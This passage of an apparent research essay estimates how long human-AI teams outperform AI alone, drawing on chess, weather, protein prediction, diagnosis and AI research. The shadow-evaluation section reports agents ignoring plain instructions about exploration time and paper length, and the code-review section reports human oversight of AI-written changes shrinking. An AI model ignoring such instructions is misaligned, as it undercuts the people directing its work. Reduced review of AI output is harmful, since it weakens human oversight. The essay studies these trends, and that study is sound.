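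Better methods have so far mostly brought physicians up to the AI's level. Physicians may need more practice to get beyond it, but the conditions for learning are worse than in chess. A chess player teamed with a computer could replay a lost game the same evening and find the mistake. Physicians may not learn whether a diagnosis was right until much later, if ever, and by the time they know a model's weaknesses, a new one may have replaced it. Even weather forecasters, who had quick feedback and decades of experience, lost their advantage once automated forecasts combined and corrected several models.

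The objection is therefore a strong one against using these experiments to measure the best possible team. Their average loss is weak evidence of what a few hundred specialists could do after years of practice with one system. It is better evidence of what happens when an organisation gives ordinary professionals a strong AI and asks them to check its work.

### Dates for diagnosis

There is no single date when AI overtook doctors at diagnosis. At the end of 2023, GPT-4 outscored the physicians tested on written cases, but they were mostly general internists with a median of three years in practice. These trials did not compare it with the best diagnosticians. The chest X-ray program still performed worse than about a fifth of radiologists, and the mammography trials do not show whether AI alone had overtaken the people who read the images.

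For physicians who consult a chatbot and then decide, the evidence suggests a complementarity period close to zero. By January 2025, about a year after GPT-4's result, a carefully designed procedure produced no measurable gain over the AI alone. A study published that June did find a gain from combining separate human and AI answers, so the period had not ended for every kind of team. Its length in medicine seems to depend as much on how people and AI share the work as on how good the AI is. Current models are stronger than those in either study, and a new test would need to compare them working alone, working with trained physicians, and in a combination where nobody can overrule a correct answer.

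## Software and AI research, where the period is still running

People who build AI now use it in their own jobs, and their companies have begun to publish figures on how much of the work it does. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, running the computers and overseeing a model's training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Programmers have the longer record with AI, so this section uses programming to date the start of the period.

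### When AI began to help programmers

For experienced programmers, the period may have started only recently. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant a code editor with a Claude model built in.

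The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. On those averages, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developer thought AI had saved about half an hour.

METR (2026) began a second trial later in 2025, but many developers would no longer do tasks without AI, as Bowley (2026) explains in *METR’s developer productivity research*. Those who gained most from it were probably the least willing to give it up, so the trial lost the people and tasks most likely to show a speedup. METR published its estimates with that warning:

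| Developers | AI tools | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later ranges include zero, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by late 2025. That puts the start date in the second half of 2025 for people working on code they know well. It may have come earlier for programmers working in unfamiliar code, who have less knowledge of their own to rely on.

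People's own estimates would also give an earlier date. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had changed the value of their work. Looking back, they estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the trial measured a slowdown, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The participants did different work from the developers in the trial, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers had misjudged their speed.

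### More code, and more of it unread

By 2026 AI had greatly increased the amount of code that programmers produced. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents (AI programs that carry out a task in many steps) that work alongside the programmer, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

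Finished software increased much less. Releases rose by only about 30%, and app marketplaces gained some new apps but no more total usage. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. In the standard formula for such a relationship, with M for the machine's work, L for the human's and equal weights for both, this gives

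output = ((M^−3 + L^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1 and M rises to 2.8, output increases by 24%. Even if M grew without limit, output would increase by no more than 26% while L stayed at 1. The equal weights are illustrative, but output would also be capped with any other weights.

Economists call inputs like these complements, which doesn't mean that the team beats the AI alone. The estimate shows that the human steps limited output while people were doing them, but not that AI would have done them worse.

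The average gain across all programmers, including those who hardly use AI, is smaller still. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the dataset behind a study of 160,000 developers, estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and raised quarterly code output by 3.6%.

In code review, another developer normally reads a change before it goes into a program and can ask for corrections or reject it, so human reviewers have a chance to override the AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set its developers a "2x" target. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests (proposed changes). The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

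The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because there were many more changes, people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The company accepted AI-written changes as often as others, after the researchers allowed for author, month and size. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on the AI's changes and took 20% longer to approve them, so the similar acceptance rate may not mean that they had little to correct. Acceptance is also a weak measure of quality, because a fault may not appear until later. Comparing later faults in the reviewed and unreviewed changes would better measure what reviewers added, though people may have skipped review mainly on the simplest changes.

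Open-source AI projects show a similar decline in human review among the heaviest AI users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period studied. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without such traces, the same as in early 2024. For changes by "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30% over the same period. These contributors may have found that review no longer improved the code, or they may have had too much to read.

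### Tasks on which AI has overtaken researchers

AI has clearly overtaken researchers on some narrow tasks. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52-fold. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

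AI therefore overtook human researchers on this task between those two months, at least when the researchers were given a day. Nobody has reported what the best researchers could do with several weeks. Anthropic designed the test, ran it and published the result.

A second comparison, also from April 2026, used a problem in AI safety: whether a weaker AI model can train a stronger one well. The score was

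share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

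Anthropic called this the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classifies the project as a verifiable task because a program could score each attempt. It puts a contest to train a small language model quickly in the same group, and agents beat the human record there too. An agent that can measure its own success can try many variations and keep whatever works, but much research can't be scored this way.

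Anthropic also tested a form of research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's next step or Claude's was better. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

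These figures show that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. If researchers choose well nine times out of ten, the test covers only the tenth decision, and a model that usually chose better there could still do worse on the other nine.

Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. This is one person's opinion of his employer's product, and interns are much less skilled than the best researchers.

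### Two whole projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on whole projects in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments.

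The agents did the engineering with almost no technical help. They searched the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers failed, though, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with hypotheses similar to the original authors' but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

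AI reviewers had also warned the agents about many of the faults that the authors later named, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. The reviews listed serious criticisms alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

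The researchers knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. They had also spent months on work that the agents had six days to do. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model does not fully explain them. Two projects make a very small sample, and newer models could already do better. The team plans to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of projects.

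AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention that the system AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But acceptance depends heavily on chance. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

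On this evidence, the complementarity period has started for some narrow research tasks but not for whole projects, where the best humans are still ahead. Even on the narrow tasks, nobody has reported whether a researcher working with the agents would beat the agents alone. On Anthropic's speed test, people may have gone straight from leading to having nothing to add.

### How much of the work people still do

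In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
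| AL3 or higher | At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 90% |
| AL4 | AI "leads": it does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution to use | None |

The AL4 share had been below 1% in February. Anthropic worked out these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models for the ratings. Outsiders can't check the figures against those records.

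Even if the ratings are accurate, they describe how people and AI divide the work, not what people contribute to the result. A supervisor who approves everything and one who stops one disastrous experiment a month could both be rated AL4.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring the human contribution by counting interventions. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

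Suppose, for example, that agents succeed at 70% of such tasks, and people intervene in 55% of those successes. The agents complete 31.5% of all tasks without help and 38.5% with it. They might have completed some of that 38.5% alone, because a researcher may step in to save time or change a detail. If no intervention caused a failure, the agents' success rate without help could be anywhere from 31.5% to 70%, so human help could add between 0 and 38.5 percentage points.

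OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. By mid-August, the agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day of human work, so each person was directing far more work than before.

These interventions seem surprising given the results of METR's best-known test, which estimates the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that such tests make AI look more independent than it is because they use tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew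 much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's test implied.

Naam has a good point about the tasks, since the agents in the shadow evaluations also did well at work that a program could check. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's researchers have been handing over more complex work as the agents improve, and two tasks that would each take a person six hours can differ greatly in difficulty. If the newer tasks are harder, the agents could improve without the measured task length rising much. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so Naam's argument rests mainly on OpenAI's data, with some from Google.

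Anthropic's figures on its workplace also suggest that its agents depend on people. The agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and the share of sessions spent setting up, directing or supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The report behind these figures also draws on 17 interviews and found that employees remain critical but contribute in different ways, according to a summary in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. An agent may be waiting for an idea that will improve its work or for someone to click "approve", and the second kind of wait slows the team down.

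### The comparison that is missing

Most of the companies' other figures measure how much AI adds to people's work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) objected to an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing, among other things, its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

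METR, an outside organisation, has since studied Anthropic's progress using data the company has not published. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration. Few others can check that guess.

Counts of code are easier to verify but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company said almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026), reports an average of more than 45 times the 2024 volume for the third quarter. The two figures are not quite comparable, because one describes a typical engineer and the other is an average, but a jump of that size probably reflects easier code production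 more than faster research.

None of these figures compares a human–AI team with the same AI working alone on the same project, so they can't show when the period will end.

Shadow evaluations could make this comparison. One agent would work alone on an unpublished question, while an identical agent with the same time and computing budget would have a researcher who could spend an hour a day reading its notes and redirecting it. The original authors would grade both papers without knowing which was which. The agents' failures suggest that a little advice might help a great deal, since a supervisor could have told them within hours that their first tests were too small to justify giving up. But the agents also ignored plain instructions about how long to explore and how long their papers could be, so good advice might not have been enough.

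AI companies could run a cheaper test on their own work. They could randomly select some of the tasks they give to agents, forbid anyone to intervene until the agent had finished, and compare the results with similar tasks where people could step in. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the human contribution was shrinking.

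## How long the periods lasted and what made them long or short

The length of the complementarity period can be estimated for only five of the fields covered so far. It ranges from about zero for physicians who consult a chatbot to as much as twenty years for freestyle chess. In the table, "unmeasured" means that nobody has made the comparison needed to set the date.

| Field | Start date | Overtaking date | End date | Length | Quality of the evidence |
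|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle chess | By 1998 | 2006 (or 1997) | 2013–2017 | 7–11 years (up to 20) | Fair: teams played engines, on unequal hardware |
| Correspondence chess | Unmeasured | 2006, taken from ordinary chess | 2017–2022 | 11–16 years | Weak: no unattended engine took part |
| Go | Unmeasured | 2016 (or 2017) | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | None: no team played an AI alone |
| Protein structure, single chains | Unmeasured | By 2006, inferred | 2020–2024 | 14–18 years, perhaps more | Fair for the end, weak for the overtaking date |
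| Protein structure, antibody complexes | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Perhaps not reached by 2024 | Unmeasured | Weak: few targets |
| Rain forecasts | Unmeasured | About 1997, inferred | 2012 | About 15 years | Good for the human gain, weak for the overtaking date |
| Hurricane tracks | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | By 2025 or 2026 | Unmeasured | Good for the end |
| Diagnosis from written cases, with a chatbot | By January 2025 | End of 2023 | By January 2025 | 0 to about 1 year | Small trials with ordinary physicians |
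| Programming and AI research | Second half of 2025, for experienced programmers | 2025–2026 on narrow tasks, not yet on whole projects | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Mostly company figures |

The agreement in length among the four longer periods is weaker than it seems, because both kinds of chess share an overtaking date and the dates for proteins and rain are estimates. Nobody tested the experts in those two fields without computers. Moving either estimate by five years would change that period's length by about a third. In diagnosis, AI beat the physicians before it measurably helped them, which is the reverse of the expected order.

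The only estimate for Go is a guess by Gwern, in a comment that avturchin reposted, that the centaur era lasted "a year at best". He assumed that a champion might have caught the kind of mistake that made AlphaGo lose a game to Lee Sedol in 2016, but thought that a human partner would have been a liability by the Ke Jie match in 2017. He may be right, but no game tested this.

### The climb to champion level

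AI Impacts has estimated a different quantity for several tasks, the time AI took to go from a beginner's level to a champion's. The poker figure comes from a separate project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

| Task | Low point | High point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
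| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, beat the top player | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998, beginner | 2018, beat a strong professional | About 21 |
| Limit Texas hold 'em poker | 1997, better than average | 2015, unbeatable | 18 |
| ImageNet, labelling photographs | 2012, untrained human | 2015, trained human | 3 |

Some of these end points are uncertain. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years, although its dates are 20 years apart. The program AlphaStar beat its opponent 5–0, but that player ranked about 13th in that year's standings, so the result shows only that AlphaStar played at a high professional level. In poker, a program from 2007 had already beaten a team of six professionals, and ending the period then would shorten it from 18 years to ten.

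The human baselines for ImageNet also come from only a few people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) based its beginner level on five people, including friends of the researchers, and its expert level on one trained person with an error rate of 5.1%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* used the same expert but counted a program as superhuman only once it had halved his error rate, which gave a period of four years.

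An AI's slow climb from beginner to champion level, about 2,000 Elo points in chess, does not necessarily lead to a long complementarity period. The length of that period depends on how far above the champion the AI must rise before human corrections stop helping, and on how fast it covers that distance.

Chess engines covered both stretches at about the same speed. On AI Impacts' figures they gained 43 points a year between 1957, when a program rated about 800, and 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902. They then gained 47 a year up to 2020, when the best engine stood at 3,558. At that pace, a period of 7 to 11 years means that people stopped helping once engines were some 330 to 520 points stronger than the champions. (The 1957 rating comes from a chart without a stated source, and engine and human ratings come from different lists, so these are rough numbers.)

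Go programs took more than 30 years to reach the top and then sped up. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that the AlphaGo of October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. The Elo formula turns that into a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.89 / 0.11) ≈ 363 points.

Chess engines needed almost eight years to gain as many rating points. A rating point doesn't measure the same amount of skill in both games, and a program may do unusually well against its own predecessor. Still, a professional who could have improved AlphaGo's play in May might well have had nothing to add by October, regardless of what had happened in the previous 30 years.

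### A model of overrides

A simple model shows what the length depends on. It is an illustration, and the rates in it are invented. Suppose an AI makes the wrong choice in a share e of decisions. A human who checks its work corrects a share d of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share f of its correct choices. The human's net contribution is

gain = d × e − f × (1 − e)

which is positive only while

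e > f / (d + f).

Let the human correct 20% of the AI's errors and spoil 0.25% of its correct choices. The threshold is 0.0025 / 0.2025, or about 1.2%. An AI that starts with a 5% error rate and keeps halving it gives these results:

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct choices spoiled | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00% | 0.24% | 4.24% |
| 2.5% | 0.50% | 0.24% | 2.24% |
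| 1.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 0.63% | 0.13% | 0.25% | 0.75% |

The human stops helping after the AI's errors have halved just over twice. That takes about four years if they halve every two years and about eight months if they halve every four months, though the person's error rate is the same in both cases.

Human skill affects the length of the period less than one might expect. Someone who corrected 40% of the AI's errors, or who spoiled half as many correct choices, would lower the threshold to an error rate of about 0.6%. This would extend the period by one more halving of the error rate, which takes two years at the slow pace and four months at the fast one. Human skill can also become less effective as the AI improves, because the AI tends to stop making obvious errors first. If the human could correct only 10% of the errors left when the error rate reached 2.5%, the period would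 end at about that point, after half the time.

Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology-policy blog, described a related pattern with a simpler model. In this model, AI adds nothing until it matches people, and soon afterwards it provides most of the improvement it ever can. The errors that disappear in that short interval are the ones a human partner could have corrected.

Wrong overrides can be accidents rather than errors of judgement. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, forum posts about that year's freestyle tournament, the player Ozymandias put the share of draws at 89% and attributed most of the blunders to mouse slips.

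In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions to AI models and to 416 online raters with no special training. Many questions concerned the oversight of AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. A Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of the questions, and the most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the reverse was true of 15.5%.

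If the raters' answers always replaced Sonnet's, they would correct 12.7 / 34.7, or 37%, of its errors and spoil 15.5 / 65.3, or 24%, of its correct answers. The threshold would be 0.24 / 0.61, or 39%, and Sonnet's error rate of 34.7% is already below it. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would be right on 78.0% of the questions. Shi and colleagues tried to get closer to that with rules for choosing between the two answers, mostly based on how confident each side was. Across the 260 set-ups they tested, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

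Showing raters the AI's suggestions made matters worse by this measure. Raters who saw Sonnet's top candidate answers spoiled fewer correct answers (about 16%), but they corrected only 20.6% of its errors, which raises the threshold to about 44%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment by an overlapping team, in which the AI was stronger relative to its raters. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining their answers added 0.4 points to the AI's score. Specialists who override the AI only when they are sure would do better than these raters, though neither experiment shows by how much.

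### What the human knows that the AI does not

People can correct more errors when they have information the AI lacks. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out how much this matters in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. Their key quantity is overlap, the share of the AI's information that the human already has. A person who weighed both sources perfectly would always improve on the AI, however strong it became, as long as they had some information it lacked.

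The result changes if the person treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray study did. A strong enough AI then does better alone than with the person, and the more their information overlaps, the less strong the AI has to be for this to happen. The table applies Amin and colleagues' formula to a case where the human's own information is as precise as the background knowledge everyone starts with, with precision defined as the inverse of the error variance.

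| Overlap | AI's precision, relative to the human's, at which it does better alone |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 times |
| 25% | 2.6 times |
| 45% | 1.5 times |
| 67% | 1.1 times |
| 75% or more | As soon as it passes the human |

This fits two of the cases well. Physicians and GPT-4 read the same written cases, so the overlap was large and the period was close to zero. Weather forecasters often had models and later observations that the statistical guidance didn't use, and they kept adding skill for many years. But the formula comes from a stylised model, and nobody has measured the overlap in either field.

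### Testing the causes against the cases

The speed of AI improvement is the best-supported explanation for how long people stayed useful. Chess engines and weather models improved gradually, and people stayed useful beside them for seven years or more. In protein structure prediction, experts kept a small lead through a decade of slow progress and lost it within a few years of AlphaFold 2. But the fields where AI improved quickly are also the recent ones, where systems were built on large neural networks, so the kind of AI could matter as much as how fast it improved.

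In weather forecasting, the length of the period also depended on more than how fast the AI improved. Human forecasters kept their lead over a single model as it steadily improved, and lost it only to programs that corrected and averaged the forecasts of several models. In the terms of the override model, the AI's error rate fell slowly, but the share of the remaining errors that a person could correct fell quickly.

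In chess, weather forecasting and protein prediction, people had the job of choosing between programs because the programs differed. Marginal Revolution argued that this job returned in chess once engines such as Stockfish and AlphaZero worked on quite different principles, but that a program then did the choosing. Differences between AI systems therefore prolong the human role only until someone automates the choice.

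A person may still give a more useful second opinion than another AI. In Shi and colleagues' data, errors had a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and 0.41 between a human and a model. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of the two models gave it would have got 74.9% of the test questions right, compared with at least 78.1% for a model and a human.

More time per decision may prolong people's useful role, but the evidence is weak. The only close comparison is between the two forms of chess, where the period is 11 to 16 years for correspondence chess and 7 to 11 for the faster form. These ranges touch, and the ceiling effect means the correspondence figure could be too high or too low. In other fields, extra time has helped only when people had something useful to do with it. Elofsson's additional work on AlphaFold 3's protein models, for example, brought no significant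 gain.

Fast feedback should reduce wrong overrides, and the contrast between weather forecasters, who had it, and physicians, who often did not, suggests that it does. But the forecasters also had far more practice with their tools, and we can't separate the two effects from the record. Go is a possible counterexample, because its players also get quick feedback and many people suspect that its period was very short, but nobody measured how long it lasted.

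Rare events seem to preserve a human role longest, though a small one. Hurricane forecasters still led on rapid intensification after losing their lead on storm tracks, and even a weak Go player can see the ring trap that defeats KataGo. The override model shows why such a role can survive. Suppose 2% of cases are unusual, and the AI errs on 10% of those but on only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.69%, which is below the 1.2% threshold, so a person who checked every case would raise it to 0.80%, while checking only the unusual cases would lower it to about 0.65%. This works only if someone can tell which cases are unusual, and if the AI's developers don't fix the weakness first.

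People can stay useful in a field long after they stop helping with its original problem if the task keeps widening, as it did in the protein trials. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division on a larger scale. Between 2023 and 2026, AI passed expert baselines on a growing number of bounded, well-specified tasks, while people kept a clear advantage in long tasks and genuinely new problems. Whether a period has ended can therefore depend on whether it is measured by the original task or the whole field.

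### From correcting answers to building the tool

In every field with a long record, some of the human work moved out of the individual decision and into the program:

| Field | What people did case by case | What took over |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Chose between engines that disagreed | A program that combines several decision-making systems |
| Weather | Corrected a model's habitual errors and weighed models against each other | Bias correction and averaging |
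| Proteins | Trimmed a protein to the part that matters | A server that can use the trimmed version |
| Go | Recognised the ring trap | Extra training on ring positions |

The process usually begins with someone correcting the same kind of error repeatedly. Once the correction is regular enough to describe, a developer can write it as a rule or collect examples to train on, and the program then applies it to every case, without misclicks or fatigue. The AI makes fewer errors, and those that remain are harder for people to correct because the ones they knew how to correct are gone. Both changes bring the end of people's useful role closer.

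People kept working after that, but on the tools themselves, including the rain program's settings and chess engines' opening books. This work does not count towards the complementarity period. A period can therefore be short even when people contribute a lot to the result, though fewer people make that contribution and they make it earlier. Counting this way can also shift credit from a tool's users to its developers, because forecasters' knowledge of a model's faults counts as machine skill once it is in the code.

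### Limits of the reference class

A forecaster might treat these fields as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will go. The class is very small, because the table has only five lengths, and the two from chess depend on the same engines and much the same community of players.

Selection also distorts the table, in both directions. It includes only fields where AI has overtaken people or come close, so work that has resisted automation is missing. This makes the period of human usefulness look shorter than it is across all work. But people organise centaur tournaments and two-decade comparisons where human-AI teams look interesting. Where an AI made the experts useless at once, probably nobody ran a contest, so the shortest periods may be missing too.

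Too much of the evidence comes from games. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index of its studies, lists five tasks, four of which are games. Games have fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice material, which makes them easy to automate and to study. When avturchin posted Gwern's comment, a reader objected that one can't generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had drawn general lessons from the same games when the centaurs were winning. That is a fair point about Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection.

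Nearly every date depends partly on judgement. Even the freestyle chess period could be 7 years or 20. Most of these periods also occurred while AI was improving slowly. In the override model, a period's length is proportional to the time it takes for errors to halve, so using the average past length as a forecast would mean assuming the old pace of progress.

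## Where the comparison with research breaks down

Writers have drawn opposite lessons from centaur chess. *How To Become A Centaur* (Case, 2018) used it as evidence for partnership between people and AI. Case objected to picturing the two as opponents in a chess game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and pointed out that human–AI teams had beaten both lone humans and lone computers in freestyle chess. Case explained this by saying that intelligence has more than one dimension. This account fits the 2005 results well, but by 2018 an engine had already won the Ultimate Challenge.

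In early 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the same history to software. According to Infobae's *La "fase centauro"* (2026), he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that software work was already in its centaur phase, that demand for engineers might even rise during it, and that it could be very brief.

Reports of the interview differ on what he said about chess. Infobae reports him saying that the cycle there took 15 or 20 years. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, which summarises a Business Insider article, reports him saying that 15 to 20 years ago a human checking an AI's moves could beat a human or an AI playing alone. That would be roughly 2006 to 2011, which agrees with the tournament results. If he meant that the cycle lasted 15 or 20 years, as Infobae reports, his figure is well above the most likely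 one for freestyle chess, 7 to 11 years, and fits only if the count starts from Deep Blue's victory in 1997. His forecast for software doesn't depend on which report is right, because he expects software to move much faster than chess did.

Dario Amodei had been more specific in January. He estimated at Davos that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, according to InformatiqueNews' *Le patron d'Anthropic, Dario Amodei, nous fait froid dans le dos*. In August, Anthropic's own index showed Claude leading 26% of the company's research and development. The index covers more than software, so it doesn't test the forecast directly, but people were still closely supervising much of the work after the first six months.

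Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, expects a longer partnership, a "cyborg era" of 10 to 20 years, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *And once they take our jobs*, which quotes his argument at length. Krier expects this because AI gains different abilities at different speeds, physical work causes delays, and companies need time to fit products to local needs and laws. He thinks the era will last at least until AI is so superior that a human gets in the way, computing power is highly abundant, bottlenecks have disappeared, and nobody wants anything specifically human.

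Only one of these conditions, the superiority of AI, directly concerns whether a person improves the result. Scarce computing power or a preference for human performers could keep people employed long after they stopped improving it. Krier is also writing about the whole economy, while AI research needs few robots and little adaptation to local law. He and Amodei could therefore both be right if the partnership lasts a few years in software and 10 to 20 years in the wider economy.

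Mowshowitz accepts that the cyborg era might last that long if AI doesn't rapidly improve itself. Much of the disagreement about the economy therefore depends on what happens in AI research.

### What could keep researchers useful for longer

Every chess game ends in a result, so a program can practise millions of times and keep whatever wins. Research often has no such score. Nobody can grade a new explanation of how a language model works as clearly as a chess game, and the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly when they had to judge whether their own tests were good enough.

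Much of AI research can be scored, however. A program can measure how fast training code runs or how well a trained model answers a fixed set of questions, and agents have already beaten researchers on some problems of this kind. A company could also shift its effort towards problems that can be scored, which would shrink the human role even if AI got no better at the others. How far the role could shrink this way depends on how much progress comes from work that nobody knows how to score, and there is no good estimate of that.

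Research results can also be slow and expensive to check. At Davos, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued that AI's progress in code and mathematics does not automatically carry over to the natural sciences, where experiments and verification remain bottlenecks. AI research is closer to software, because an agent can run an experiment and read the result on a computer. But training a full-sized model takes a lot of time and money, so researchers have to guess from small experiments what will work on a large scale. Judgement should therefore matter more in AI research than in a game that can be replayed in minutes.

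Slow results also make it harder for the researcher to learn when to overrule the AI. Weather forecasters found out within days whether an override had been right, while physicians often never found out. A researcher who sees only a handful of large training runs has few chances to check their overrides.

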